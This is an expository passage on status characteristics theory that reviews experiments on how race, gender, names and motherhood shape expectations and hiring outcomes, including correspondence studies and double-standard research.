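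Zelditch, Patrick Lauderdale and Steven Stublarec report two further experiments in *How are inconsistencies between status and ability resolved?* The experiments tested combining against two older ideas from sociology. Everett Hughes had written about status dilemmas, such as that of a white patient unsure whether to treat a Black doctor as a doctor or as a Black man. Gerhard Lenski had studied status crystallisation, the degree to which a person's different ranks line up. Participants showed no sign of either and combined what they knew. Berger and Wagner (1975), in *Paths of consistent and inconsistent status information and the induction of relevance*, found that people also combined characteristics that bear on a task inversely, so that having more of one implies doing worse, with the rest.

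The model did worse in experiments by Larry Hembroff, Michael Martin and Jane Sell. They told students their scores on several tests that supposedly measured parts of a single ability, and sometimes the scores contradicted one another. Across all fifteen conditions, the model's errors were far too large to be due to chance. Balkwell suggested that people who hear that they are both very good and very bad at the same thing stop believing the tests. When he left out the conditions with the most contradictory scores, the model fitted acceptably. His explanation is reasonable, but he proposed it after seeing where the model failed.

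Attenuation has less support than the general idea of combining. In Freese and Cohen's data, as Balkwell corrected them, a difference in age separated high- and low-status participants by 10 percentage points and a difference in two abilities separated them by 17, which is less than double, as attenuation predicts. A 1970 experiment by Berger, Fişek and Paul Crosbie found the opposite pattern. They told participants that two abilities both mattered for the task. P(s) was 0.662 when the participant and partner were each better at one ability, 0.719 when the participant was better at one and equal at the other, and 0.821 when the participant was better at both. The second advantage added more than the first, whereas the model predicts that it should add slightly less. The experiment therefore doesn't support attenuation, but it is only weak evidence against it because the gap is within the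 range of chance.

### A Black woman lawyer

The model becomes harder to apply when one person belongs to several categories. Suppose a Black woman who is a lawyer and a white man who drives a delivery van sit on a committee choosing a playground design, and both hold the usual status beliefs about race, gender and occupation. Her race and gender together contribute −0.332 to her expectation and her occupation contributes +0.183, for a total of −0.149. This gives him an advantage of 0.298. If their jobs had been of equal status, his advantage would have been 0.664.

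When the committee turns to the builder's contract, the lawyer's occupation bears on the task, so its paths shorten to three and four links and contribute +0.410. Her expectation becomes +0.078, and she leads by only 0.157, which is implausibly little because most van drivers would defer to a lawyer about a contract. The obvious fix is to treat a legal qualification as proven ability at legal tasks, with paths of two and three links, which raises her lead to 0.834. Both diagrams are defensible, but the second gives a lead about five times as large. Experimenters in the laboratory fix the links by telling participants what is relevant, but elsewhere the analyst has to choose them, and an analyst who already knows the outcome can choose the diagram that fits it.

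Her disadvantage against a white man who is also a lawyer is 0.558 on the contract, compared with 0.664 on the playground. Their shared qualification narrows the gap because it raises expectations of her more than of him. Attenuation reduces its effect for him because race and gender already favour him.

These calculations treat every difference in occupation as equal, so the lawyer gains as much over an accountant as over a van driver. *Graded Status Characteristics and Expectation States* (2011) adds weights for characteristics with more than two ordered states. The revised model agrees with four earlier experiments and fits newly collected data better than the original model does. How people learn about a characteristic may matter too. Dilks, McGrimmon and Thye, in *Assessing the Impact of Status Information Conveyance*, reanalysed an experiment in which participants read testimony from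 a drunk-driving case and recommended a sentence. Status conveyed through expressive cues, a category that includes accent and style of speech, affected the sentence more than status stated outright. Sentencing is not a shared task, so the result does not transfer directly to the committee, but it raises the possibility that a lawyer's accent would count for more than her job title.

### Do race and gender simply add up?

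A more basic objection is that people may not judge a Black woman by combining their beliefs about Black people with their beliefs about women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term *intersectionality* in 1989, made this argument through discrimination law. In a 1976 case, five Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off workers by seniority. The court refused to consider discrimination against Black women as a distinct claim. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white.

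People may mostly picture white women when they think of women, and Black men when they think of Black people. Their status beliefs about Black women could then differ from anything implied by their beliefs about women and about Black people. Robert Livingston, Ashleigh Rosette and Ella Washington reported evidence of this in 2012. In their experiment, white women and Black men who led in a dominant manner received less status than those who led more considerately, but Black women and white men did not. If race and gender each brought a penalty for dominance and the penalties combined, Black women should have received the largest penalty.

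Defenders of the model can reply that this experiment concerned a leader's manner, and that people may resent dominance in someone they consider competent. Expectation states theory covers that reaction separately, in its work on legitimacy. The reply is fair, but it means that the path model alone cannot predict how much respect a Black woman leader will receive.

Defenders can also add "Black woman" to the model as a separate characteristic, if people share a belief about Black women in particular. This is consistent with the theory, which has never included the claim that attributes have status by nature. But researchers could then no longer work out a Black woman's position from what they know about race and gender, and would have to measure the belief separately for every combination. Correll and Watts address a related question in a project on people whose role and social category differ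 in status, such as Black women engineers. In the path model, by contrast, an occupation has the same value whoever holds it.

The laboratory evidence that people combine characteristics is inconclusive. The experiments that Balkwell analysed set one category, such as age or race, against tested abilities, or tested abilities against one another, but never two categories against each other. Marjorie Seashore did vary a partner's race and education together, but found no differences. A direct test would compare how white women, Black men and Black women respond to the same white male partner on a neutral task. With the typical constants, the model predicts a P(s) of about 0.60 for both white women and Black men and 0.57 for Black women. The difference between sergeants facing an airman and sergeants facing a captain was twice as large as this three-point gap, and chance could easily have produced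 it. Detecting the smaller gap would take far more participants than most experiments in this tradition have had.

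## Names as signals of status

Laboratory experiments on status are usually too small to show how race and gender combine. Field experiments on hiring can involve tens of thousands of job applications, but the employers never meet the applicants and infer race and gender from their names. The results therefore depend on what people associate with those names.

### What kind of sign a name is

A status cue is anything people can use to identify differences in status between themselves and others. *Testing the Strict Dependence Argument* (Burrill, 2018) describes a typology by Berger, Webster, Ridgeway and Rosenholtz (1986) that classifies cues along two dimensions. The first distinguishes categorical cues, which show what kind of person someone is, from task cues, which show how well they are doing, or expect to do, at the task. The second distinguishes indicative cues, which are deliberate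 claims, from expressive cues, which come through in a person's manner.

| | Categorical cue | Task cue |
|---|---|---|
| Indicative | Saying "I'm a retired judge" | Saying "I know how to deal with this problem" |
| Expressive | An accent | Answering quickly in a confident tone |

A name is a categorical cue, but it does not fit neatly into either row. Applicants write their names deliberately, but only because the form requires it. Someone who adds "Dr" is claiming a rank, unlike someone who writes "Latoya".

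A name usually signals a status characteristic, such as gender, race or age, rather than being one itself. Few people have a view on whether Allisons are more competent than Jills, but many have beliefs about women, Black people or old people, and they use names to infer who belongs to these groups. If they misread a name, they apply beliefs about the wrong group.

Other cues can support or undercut a name. In *Status cues and the formation of expectations*, Fişek, Norman and Berger (2005) added the 1986 ideas to the formal theory using the concept of a cue gestalt, the combined effect of all the cues a person gives. A gestalt has less effect on expectations if its cues are weak or contradict one another. In a meeting, status may itself produce some of these cues. The 1986 typology came with an argument that people who expect to do badly also give weaker task cues. In a 1985 experiment, Ridgeway,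 Berger and Smith found that status predicted how quickly people answered and how long they held a partner's gaze, but not how loudly they spoke. Burrill found only partial support: participants with low expectations of themselves were slower to make an initial choice, but did not change speed when their expectations changed. A written application has no voice or gaze, so there are fewer cues to support or undercut the name.

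### From name to category to competence

Suppose a recruiter is filling an office job and reads an application from Lakisha Washington. Status characteristics theory predicts that her name will lower her chances if three premises hold:

1. The recruiter notices the name and infers that she is a Black woman.
2. The recruiter knows a status belief that ranks this category below that of other applicants.
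3. Nothing shows the recruiter that the category is irrelevant to the job, so the belief lowers the expectation of how well she would do it.

A recruiter does not infer competence from a name if they skip it, if the employer removes names from applications, or if the name does not suggest a category. The inference also has no effect if the recruiter knows of no status belief about that category, if all the applicants appear to belong to the same category, or if the recruiter has good reason to think that race and gender have nothing to do with office work. Evidence that Lakisha Washington is good at the job is not enough to stop the inference, because in the combining model such evidence outweighs the category but does not cancel it.

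The theory was built for people comparing themselves with a partner, so it needs a small extension to cover a recruiter comparing applicants with one another. The extension is reasonable because the recruiter is still making a choice that can turn out well or badly.

### Experiments that change only the name

Discrimination is hard to detect by comparing the careers of similar workers, because employers see things about applicants that surveys do not record. Researchers therefore sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew the purpose of the study. In a correspondence experiment, researchers instead send employers invented applications with randomly assigned names. The same résumé sometimes has a Black name and sometimes a white one, so apart from chance, any difference in employers' responses must come from the name.

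Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and put a distinctively Black name on one résumé in each pair. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are much more common among Black people but were not recognised as Black by many of those asked.

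In *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters report a much larger experiment than Bertrand and Mullainathan's, run between 2019 and 2021. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They sent up to four pairs of applications for each job, with a Black name and a white name in each pair. They counted any attempt to contact the applicant within 30 days, while Bertrand and Mullainathan counted requests for an interview.

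| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Response rate, white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Response rate, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| White rate divided by Black rate | 1.50 | 1.09 |

In the earlier experiment, an applicant with a white name needed about 10 applications to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name needed about 15. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience. The gap in the later experiment looks far smaller as a ratio, mainly because the employers contacted many more applicants of both races, but the two gaps are fairly close in percentage points.

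Bertrand and Mullainathan could say little about individual employers because they sent each one only a few résumés. Nobody got a callback at 83% of the advertisements. Employers favoured the white applicants at 8.4% of the advertisements and the Black applicants at 3.5%. Kline and colleagues sent enough applications to estimate the gap in contact rates between white and Black applicants at each company. The average gap was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 after they removed the variation due to chance. A company one standard deviation above the average therefore had a gap of about 4 points, and a company one below had almost none. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, of which about one at most should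 be a false positive.

This spread is hard to explain by status beliefs alone. Recruiters across the country are presumably familiar with much the same beliefs, and the gap varied little from state to state, but it differed widely between companies and persisted within them. The gap was much smaller at companies that called applicants from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that hiring procedures affect whether a belief influences the decision. The supplier of a company's hiring website made little difference, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software caused the variation.

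On average, men and women were equally likely to hear back, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Clothing shops tended to prefer women, and wholesalers of durable goods men. The theory predicts this if recruiters associate different jobs with different sexes, though employers guessing at customers' preferences might choose the same way.

The results for race and gender do not fit the combining model. The model predicts that the penalty for a Black name should be slightly smaller for women than for men if gender also counts against women, and the same if gender has no effect. Kline and colleagues found that the penalty was about 1.4 points larger for women. This was one of several comparisons, and a joint test of all of them was only marginally significant. Still, the result supports critics who say that people's judgements of Black women are not the sum of their beliefs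 about race and gender.

### Race or class?

A name can suggest social class as well as race, so an employer who rejects a Latoya may be reacting to her presumed upbringing. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by finding, for each first name, the proportion of mothers who had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class, names from better-educated families should have received more callbacks. Instead, the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four groups of names, ranging from −0.03 for white men's names to −0.60 for Black men's, although none was statistically significant. Kenya and Latonya had similar callback rates, 8.7% and 9.1%, although 70% of Kenyas' mothers had finished high school and only 31% of Latonyas' had. A good address also helped Black applicants no more than white ones, although it should have helped them more if their names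 were mainly signs of poverty.

This test had only about 200 résumés for each female name and 70 for each male name, so the rates for individual names are imprecise. It also used the real backgrounds of people with each name, whereas employers act on the backgrounds they imagine.

For *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 Americans in an online survey which race they associated with names from a list of 200. Black names differ in the education of the mothers who choose them. In New York birth records, about 92% of the children named either DaQuan or Jabari had Black mothers. But only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. Respondents recognised Black names from the least educated quarter of families, such as DaQuan, as Black 91.8% of the time, compared with 59.5% for Black names from the most educated quarter.

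Choosing different names does not easily separate race from class, because employers recognise some Black applicants' names as Black more often than others. Suppose employers ignore class and call an applicant 3 percentage points less often whenever they realise that the applicant is Black, but treat everyone else as white. Names from the least educated families will then show a gap of about 2.8 points, and names from the most educated a gap of about 1.8. A researcher could easily mistake that difference for an effect of class.

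People also infer class from names. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, combined five surveys with 11,530 respondents. On average, respondents guessed that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with white or Asian names, and ranked people with Hispanic names lower still. In one survey, respondents were told what degree each person held, but still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names and the same degree. The difference was much smaller, though still present, when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

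Butler and Homola defended the method in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*. They used public records and an experiment with many names to test whether people were responding to race or to something else, and found no sign that class explained the responses. Crabtree and colleagues caution that their own surveys asked respondents to think about class, which recruiters are not asked to do. The two results are compatible, because people may be able to guess someone's class from a name without acting on the guess.

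Crabtree and colleagues leave open whether the class signal in names is a flaw in the experiments or part of what they should measure. The answer depends on why employers infer class from a name. If they assume that someone is poor because she is Black, that assumption is one way race harms her, and excluding it from the measurement would understate the harm. If they think DaQuan is poorer than Jabari while believing both are Black, the name signals something besides race. In further surveys of 7,695 people, Gaddis examined whether perceptions of class match the names that richer and poorer parents actually choose.

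The confound is less of a problem for status characteristics theory, because class is itself a diffuse characteristic. In the combining model, an applicant who ranks below the others on race alone has an expectation of −0.183, compared with −0.332 for one who ranks below them on both race and class. The class signal could account for up to about 45% of the total effect. That would change how much of the gap researchers should attribute to race, but the name would still lower the applicant's status.

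### Difficult names

Some names are ambiguous signals of race. Fewer than 65% of Gaddis's respondents thought Bria or Jasmine was Black, even with a surname common among Black people. When a name is ambiguous, some recruiters will apply a belief about Black applicants and others will not, so the average effect shrinks. Gaddis mentions three experiments on for-profit colleges, run at about the same time, that reached different conclusions about race. One used surnames common among Black people with generic or white first names and found no discrimination, possibly because employers did not notice the signal. Ambiguous names are also the norm. Only about 19% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did, so experiments with distinctive names do not describe the average Black applicant.

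If Claire Becker took her husband's surname, Hernandez, and applied for a new job, most recruiters would take her to be Hispanic. Gaddis's respondents identified white first names as white 92.4% of the time with a typically white surname but only 17.8% of the time with a Hispanic one. On the evidence of Crabtree and colleagues, recruiters may also assume that she has less education than if she had kept her old name. The new surname changes the cue but not her ethnicity or career, which is why it helps to distinguish cues from characteristics. At an interview, her appearance and accent may contradict the name and weaken its effect.

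An engineer called Oluwaseun who applies as Sean is trying to keep the recruiter from inferring where he comes from. A degree from Lagos would still reveal it, and so might his accent at the interview, but there he can also give task cues. *The impact of task and categorical cues on social influence* (2000) extends the 1986 theory with the argument that fluent speech may reduce or overcome the effect of an ethnic accent. If so, the new name is useful mainly because it gets him an interview, where he can show what he knows.

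In Massachusetts, a job applicant called Kennedy may benefit from the name even if she is no relation. The recruiter may infer that she belongs to a broader category, such as people from rich or well-connected families. But if people widely believe that members of one particular family are worthier and more capable than others, belonging to that family is itself a status characteristic, and the surname is very close to being that characteristic. A surname famous in only one field, such as that of a great violinist, should raise expectations mainly for related work.

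### Why employers did not call

The callback gap could have several causes. Employers may dislike hiring or working with Black people, which economists call taste-based discrimination. They may use race to guess at skills that the résumé does not show, which is statistical discrimination. Or they may expect less of applicants from a lower-status category. Because all three explanations predict fewer calls to applicants with names like Lakisha Washington, researchers have tried to distinguish them by studying when the gap grows or shrinks.

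Résumé quality offers one test of why employers discriminate by name. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names. Taste-based discrimination should produce the opposite pattern, because an employer loses more by turning away a better Black applicant. Statistical discrimination should too, because credentials ought to reduce doubts about unseen skills. Employers might trust the same credentials less when a Black applicant lists them, but many of them were easy to check.

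The combining model does not predict the pattern either. If race and résumé quality each contribute 0.183, a better résumé raises expectations by the same amount for both groups, from 0 to +0.332 for a white applicant and from −0.332 to 0 for a Black applicant. To explain the pattern, a status account must also assume that recruiters see the same credential as less impressive when a lower-status person holds it. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest a simpler explanation, that busy recruiters may stop reading when they see a Black name. The pattern could also be due to chance, since the two improvements differ by 1.8 points, little more than one standard error.

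Evidence on customers and profits is mixed. Bertrand and Mullainathan found about the same gap in every kind of job, including those that called for communication skills, which counts against the idea that employers were catering to prejudiced customers. Kline and colleagues, with far more data, found larger gaps in industries where workers deal with people and smaller gaps at more profitable companies. The economist Gary Becker had predicted the link with profits, arguing that prejudice costs employers money. But a mistaken belief about competence also costs money, so the result does not favour dislike over status as the explanation.

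Status characteristics theory is about expectations, but callback experiments record only whether an employer responded. Kline and colleagues say they aimed to measure unequal treatment "however motivated", which suits the law, since American employers may not reject someone for being Black whatever their reason. But an employer who thought Black and white applicants equally able, and believed that customers disagreed, would produce the same gap in callbacks. The theory also predicts that people in the lower-status category will themselves defer, which experiments with invented applicants cannot test.

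Asking evaluators to rate a piece of work before they choose whom to hire helps to distinguish status effects from statistical discrimination. It would also help to identify dislike, because evaluators who simply dislike Black colleagues might rate the work fairly and still not want to hire the person who did it.

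## How the same performance earns different credit

Recruiters in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment may have given Black applicants less credit for a better résumé because they wanted more evidence of ability from them than from white applicants. The sociologist Martha Foschi proposed in 1989 that people commonly hold lower-status people to this stricter standard. Her theory of double standards extends status characteristics theory from what people expect of someone to what they conclude after seeing that person's work.

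### Two pass marks

Foschi (2006), in *On the Application-Files Design for the Study of Competence and Double Standards*, defines competence standards as norms about what someone must do before others infer that they have an ability. People use a double standard when these norms depend on who is performing, for example on their sex or ethnicity. Clemons Doerer (2013), in *Double Standards and Selection*, gives the example of an employer who requires 70% correct answers from one group and 80% from another.

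Suppose Paul and Nina both score 75% on a test, and the employer assessing them regards men as more competent. Paul's score is about what the employer expected, so it confirms the belief that he is able. Nina's score is a surprise, so the employer looks at it harder and wonders whether the questions were easy or she was lucky. The employer wants more evidence before crediting her with the same ability.

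A small difference in pass marks can have large effects. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women take the test, and that both sexes' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. If the pass mark is 70 for men and 80 for women, half of the men pass but only about 16% of the women do. If the employer raises both pass marks by ten points, about 16% of the men and 2% of the women pass. The ratio of men to women among those who pass rises from about three to one to about seven to one, although the pass marks are still ten points apart.

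The employer needs less evidence to decide that Nina lacks ability than to decide the same about Paul, because a poor result from her is no surprise. The employer might judge Nina incompetent if she scores below 60%, but Paul only if he scores below 50%. If both score 55%, the employer would conclude that Nina cannot do the job but that Paul had a bad day.

Double standards also limit how far Anna's record at estimating can outweigh her gender in the combining model. If she and Mark hold her to a stricter standard, her record must be better than his before it counts at all.

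### Seeing the work, judging it and describing it

A double standard differs from a biased reading of the work. An evaluator who expects little of Nina may honestly think her essay weaker than an identical one by Paul. An evaluator with a double standard can agree that both essays scored 75% and still draw different conclusions about the writers' ability. Anonymous marking would correct the biased reading, but an employer who then learns whose score is whose can still apply two pass marks. Fixing a single pass mark in advance is a better remedy for the double standard.

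The social psychologist Monica Biernat studies a different effect, called shifting standards, which can look like the opposite of a double standard. According to an article published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people judged men and women equally "tall" but gave the men more feet and inches. They rated a woman applying to be a chief of staff as more "competent" than an otherwise identical man, but also judged that she had objectively less skill. The explanation is that adjectives invite comparison within a group, so "competent" can mean "competent for a woman", whereas inches and dollars mean the same for everyone.

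In 1997 Monica Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz reported that lower-status groups faced lower standards for minimum competence but higher standards for proving ability. A woman might therefore reach a shortlist more easily than a man, because she looks good for a woman, but then need stronger evidence than he would to get the job.

The wording of a question can also conceal a double standard. *Assessing and Blocking Double Standards for Competence* (Foschi, Ndobo and Faure, 2019) reviewed 17 experiments and found substantial support for the theory. But evaluators often did not use a double standard when asked specifically about competence, and were more likely to use one when asked a broader question, such as whether someone was suitable. An evaluator can therefore call a woman competent and still decide that she is not right for the post.

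### Foschi's experiments

In 1996 Foschi reported two experiments in which a man and a woman worked on a perceptual task, first separately and then as a team. In the first experiment, men and women performed equally well, but participants held women to a stricter standard of competence. The difference was larger in the standards they set for their partners than in those they set for themselves. Their ratings of their own and their partner's competence matched the standards they reported, as the theory predicts.

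In the second experiment, Foschi varied how accountable participants were for their assessments. Participants with little accountability again set a stricter standard for women. When she increased accountability, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In a 1994 study by Foschi, Lai and Sigerson, participants read application files for engineering jobs and chose between a man and a woman with average but slightly different academic records. For some participants the man had the better record, and for others the woman did. Male participants chose the better-qualified man more often than the better-qualified woman, and rated him as more competent and more suitable. Female participants treated the two alike.

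The women's answers fit the theory poorly, because it predicts the same bias in both sexes. Barnum and colleagues' account allows that the women's loyalty to their own sex may have cancelled the effect of the belief. If so, loyalty could also explain some of the men's preference for men, and the experiment cannot show how much.

Clemons Doerer adapted Foschi's materials to study race. She asked 43 people to choose between a Black and a white applicant with similar class standing, and found that they judged the white applicant by a more lenient standard. Another 53 people made the same kind of choice after hearing that they might have to justify it, and they relied less on a double standard.

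These results suggest an easy remedy, but the samples are small, and a difference that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. Foschi and colleagues propose two other ways to block double standards. One is to make the performers seem more alike, and the other is to break the association between high status and good work and between low status and poor work.

### The motherhood experiment

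In American surveys, mothers earned about 5% less per child than other women, even after researchers allowed for education, experience and occupation. Career breaks, part-time work and lost seniority explained no more than about a third of this gap. The rest could reflect discrimination or lower productivity, but researchers cannot tell which from these surveys because they do not measure productivity directly.

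In *Getting a Job*, Correll, Benard and Paik (2007) proposed that motherhood is a status characteristic at work. They argued that people form expectations about effort as well as ability. Many Americans believe that a good mother is always available to her children and that an ideal worker is always available to the employer, so they expect mothers to put less effort into their jobs. Few people see a conflict between being a good father and being a good employee. The belief about mothers may be inaccurate, since an earlier study found that they attached as much importance to their work as other women did.

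Correll and colleagues distinguish status-based discrimination from statistical discrimination with the example of a mother and a father who are equally productive and who each left work early twice last month. An employer who discriminates only statistically has no reason to judge them differently, but one influenced by status might assume that the mother left to look after her children and the father to meet clients.

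Correll and colleagues recruited 192 paid undergraduates, 84 men and 108 women, and excluded four who became suspicious. They told participants that a Californian communications company wanted young people's views on candidates to head its East Coast marketing department, and that those views would affect the decision. Each participant read two applicants' files, which contained a résumé, a fact sheet and notes from a screening interview. Sixty other people had rated the two résumés equally good when nothing in them indicated race, sex or parenthood.

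The two applicants in a pair always had names that signalled the same sex and race, but only one was a parent. The parent's résumé listed a post as coordinator of a parent-teacher association, and the interviewer's notes mentioned two children. The other applicant raised funds for a neighbourhood association, and the notes mentioned only a spouse. The researchers presented each résumé as the parent's to half of the participants, so that any remaining difference in quality between the résumés would cancel out.

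Correll and colleagues made parenthood salient by using pairs of applicants in which one was a parent and the other was not. In an earlier experiment by Kathleen Fuegen and colleagues, each evaluator saw one applicant, and the standard for mothers was slightly but not significantly higher. Correll and colleagues suggest that parenthood was probably not salient there. Amy Cuddy and colleagues had evaluators rate several people, but those people also differed in age, sex and education, so attenuation would have weakened the effect of parenthood. A pair that differs only in parenthood isolates that effect. Employers usually compare applicants too, but they rarely choose between two whose only notable difference is that one has a child. The design therefore makes the penalty easier to detect and may overstate its usual size.

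| Average rating or share of applicants | Mothers | Childless women | Fathers | Childless men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, from 1 to 7 | 5.19 | 5.75 | 5.51 | 5.44 |
| Share of colleagues the applicant would exceed in commitment | 67% | 79% | 79% | 74% |
| Percentile needed on a management exam | 72.4 | 67.9 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Days late or leaving early allowed per month | 3.16 | 3.73 | 3.69 | 3.16 |
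| Recommended salary | $137,000 | $148,000 | $150,000 | $144,000 |
| Recommended for management training | 69% | 86% | 94% | 85% |
| Recommended for hire | 47% | 84% | 73% | 62% |

("Childless" here means that the file did not mention children.)

Mothers did worse than childless women on every measure, while fathers did as well as childless men or better. Male and female participants both penalised mothers, as the theory predicts, whereas male and female evaluators in the 1994 engineering study differed in their judgements. Shifting standards should have raised mothers' scores on the competence scale, because it consists of adjectives, but mothers scored lower on it as well as on salary.

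The evidence for a double standard is more modest. Participants wanted mothers to score 4.5 percentile points higher on the exam than childless women, which seems too little to explain a 37-point gap in hiring recommendations. They allowed mothers to be late less often than childless women and fathers, but as often as childless men.

The results for race do not fit the theory well. Race should have had little effect because both applicants in a pair were of the same race, but participants recommended about $6,800 less for Black applicants than for white applicants, even though they rated the two groups as equally competent and committed. Correll and colleagues conclude that some other mechanism was at work. Black and white mothers faced similar penalties, except that participants thought Black mothers were less likely to be promoted.

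### Do low expectations cause the penalty?

If people penalise mothers because they expect less of them, the penalty should shrink when mothers and childless women receive equal ratings for competence and commitment. Correll and colleagues tested this by holding those ratings constant, which reduced the estimated penalty by 46% for salary, 42% for hiring, 37% for promotion and 31% for management training.

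Low expectations therefore seem to explain a substantial part of the penalty, but more than half of it remains unexplained for every decision. Correll and colleagues suggest that some evaluators may consider mothers capable and committed but think they belong at home. Others may expect a mother to have more children and work less later. The ratings also measure expectations imprecisely, which would make the test understate the role of expectations.

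Another weakness of the test is that the ratings may partly reflect the decisions, because the researchers varied parenthood but not competence or commitment. Participants rated competence straight after reading each file, before recommending anyone, but rated commitment on the same form as their recommendations. Someone who had decided against a mother could have marked down her commitment to justify the choice.

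### What employers did

Undergraduates have little experience of hiring, so Correll and colleagues also ran a correspondence experiment. Over 18 months they answered 638 newspaper advertisements for entry- and mid-level marketing and business jobs in a large north-eastern American city. Each employer received two applications, a day apart, from applicants of the same sex with white names. One applicant was a parent, an officer of an elementary school's parent-teacher association who was moving to the city with a "family". The other was an officer of a college alumni association and did not mention a family.

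| Applicant | Applications | Callbacks | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 320 | 10 | 3.1% |
| Childless women | 320 | 21 | 6.6% |
| Fathers | 318 | 16 | 5.0% |
| Childless men | 318 | 9 | 2.8% |

Mothers got about one callback for every 32 applications, and childless women about one for every 15. The difference was statistically significant, but it would have missed the usual threshold if one callback had gone to a mother instead of a childless woman. Childless men did no better than fathers, which suggests that the gap between the women did not arise because employers were more impressed by the alumni post that childless applicants listed.

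Callbacks do not show why employers treated mothers differently, so the experiment supports the status explanation only when combined with the results of the laboratory study, which used similar résumés and a similar job.

### Has bias against women in hiring disappeared?

Childless women did better than childless men in both studies. The women received more than twice as many callbacks as the men, though the two groups applied to different employers. Correll and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that evaluators may see a woman without children as unusually committed to her career, or may rate her generously to make up for marking down the mother.

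In *On the Trajectory of Discrimination* (2023), Michael Schaerer and colleagues pooled 85 field experiments on gender and hiring from 1976 to 2020, with more than 361,000 applications. In jobs associated with men or with neither sex, employers' preference for men shrank over the decades, and from 2009 onwards it had disappeared and, if anything, slightly reversed. Bias against men in jobs associated with women stayed about the same. Scientists and members of the public, asked to predict the results, expected bias against women to decline but overestimated how much remained. Kline and colleagues' finding of no average gap between men and women fits this pattern.

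A decline fits the theory if fewer people now believe that men are more competent. As that belief fades, employers should stop requiring more evidence from women, and if it reverses, they should start requiring more from men. Opinion polls measure the belief separately. Alice Eagly and colleagues combined 16 national American polls from 1946 to 2018 and found that people increasingly saw the sexes as equally competent. Among those who saw a difference, a growing share thought women were more competent.

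Changing beliefs explain only part of what Schaerer and colleagues found. The theory predicts that men will keep an advantage in jobs that people still associate with men. That advantage disappeared, which suggests that employers had other reasons to call women back, such as wanting more of them in a mostly male workforce. An employer could still expect less of women but judge them by a more lenient standard, which researchers call a reverse double standard. Callback rates alone cannot show whether employers did this or really changed their expectations.

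Callbacks also record only the first stage of hiring, where Biernat's work suggests that lower-status applicants may face a lower bar. Women could therefore be called back at the same rate as men and still face a stricter standard at the interview or when a manager considers them for promotion. Some evidence of double standards comes from outside the laboratory. *Pursuing Quality* is a field study of investment professionals who shared recommendations on an online platform and had a financial reason to judge them fairly. It found that double standards were most likely to disadvantage women when searching took evaluators a lot of time and effort, which increase with the number of candidates. *Women at Work*, a review of decades of research, similarly concludes that whether a person's gender leads to discrimination depends on the conditions.

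Beliefs about women can change without beliefs about mothers changing too. In Correll and colleagues' experiment, which compared mothers, fathers, childless women and childless men, participants rated childless women as the most competent and mothers as the least. A correspondence experiment in which no applicant mentions children could find that employers treat men and women equally and still miss a penalty for mothers.

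## How status beliefs arise and why people act on beliefs they do not share

The experiments on sergeants, mothers and job applicants all relied on rankings that people already knew, but such rankings differ between countries and periods. Walker, Webster and Bianchi (2011), in *Testing the spread of status value theory*, note that the distinction between Ashkenazi and Sephardic Jews carries status in Israel, but most Americans would not recognise it. They add that motherhood, a disadvantage at work today, might once have brought women advantages. If no attribute has status by nature, something must turn differences between people into rankings.

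### From a difference to a ranking

In 1991 Ridgeway proposed an explanation of how status beliefs arise, later called status construction theory. It starts from a nominal characteristic, a difference that people notice but do not rank. Suppose a river divides a town and nobody thinks better of one bank than the other, but northerners are somewhat richer because the harbour happens to be on their side.

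1. People from the two banks meet to get something done, such as planning flood defences. Often one of them is richer as well as from the other bank. Ridgeway calls these encounters doubly dissimilar.
2. The richer person usually ends up with more influence, because people take money as a sign of ability.
3. Nobody sees exactly why one person led and the other followed, but everyone knows which bank each came from. After several such meetings, the participants conclude that northerners are more capable.
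4. They take this belief into later meetings and defer even to northerners who are no richer than they are.
5. The people they treat in this way learn the belief from the treatment, and so do onlookers.

The original advantage does not have to be large. Suppose that 60% of northerners and 40% of southerners are rich, and people meet at random. Only the northerner is rich in 36% of the meetings between a northerner and a southerner, and only the southerner is rich in 16%. The northerner is therefore the richer person in 69% of the encounters where the two differ in both region and wealth. If the richer person always leads, 83% of people who have been through five such encounters will have seen northerners lead more often than southerners. In a real town the belief would form more slowly, because people mostly meet others like themselves and the rich do not always lead.

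In 1997 Ridgeway and Balkwell simulated how a belief would spread through a population as people met. They found that a widely shared belief favouring the richer category would emerge if encounters create and spread beliefs as the theory assumes. A simulation cannot show that encounters do this, so Ridgeway and her colleagues tested the assumption in the laboratory.

### Invented differences

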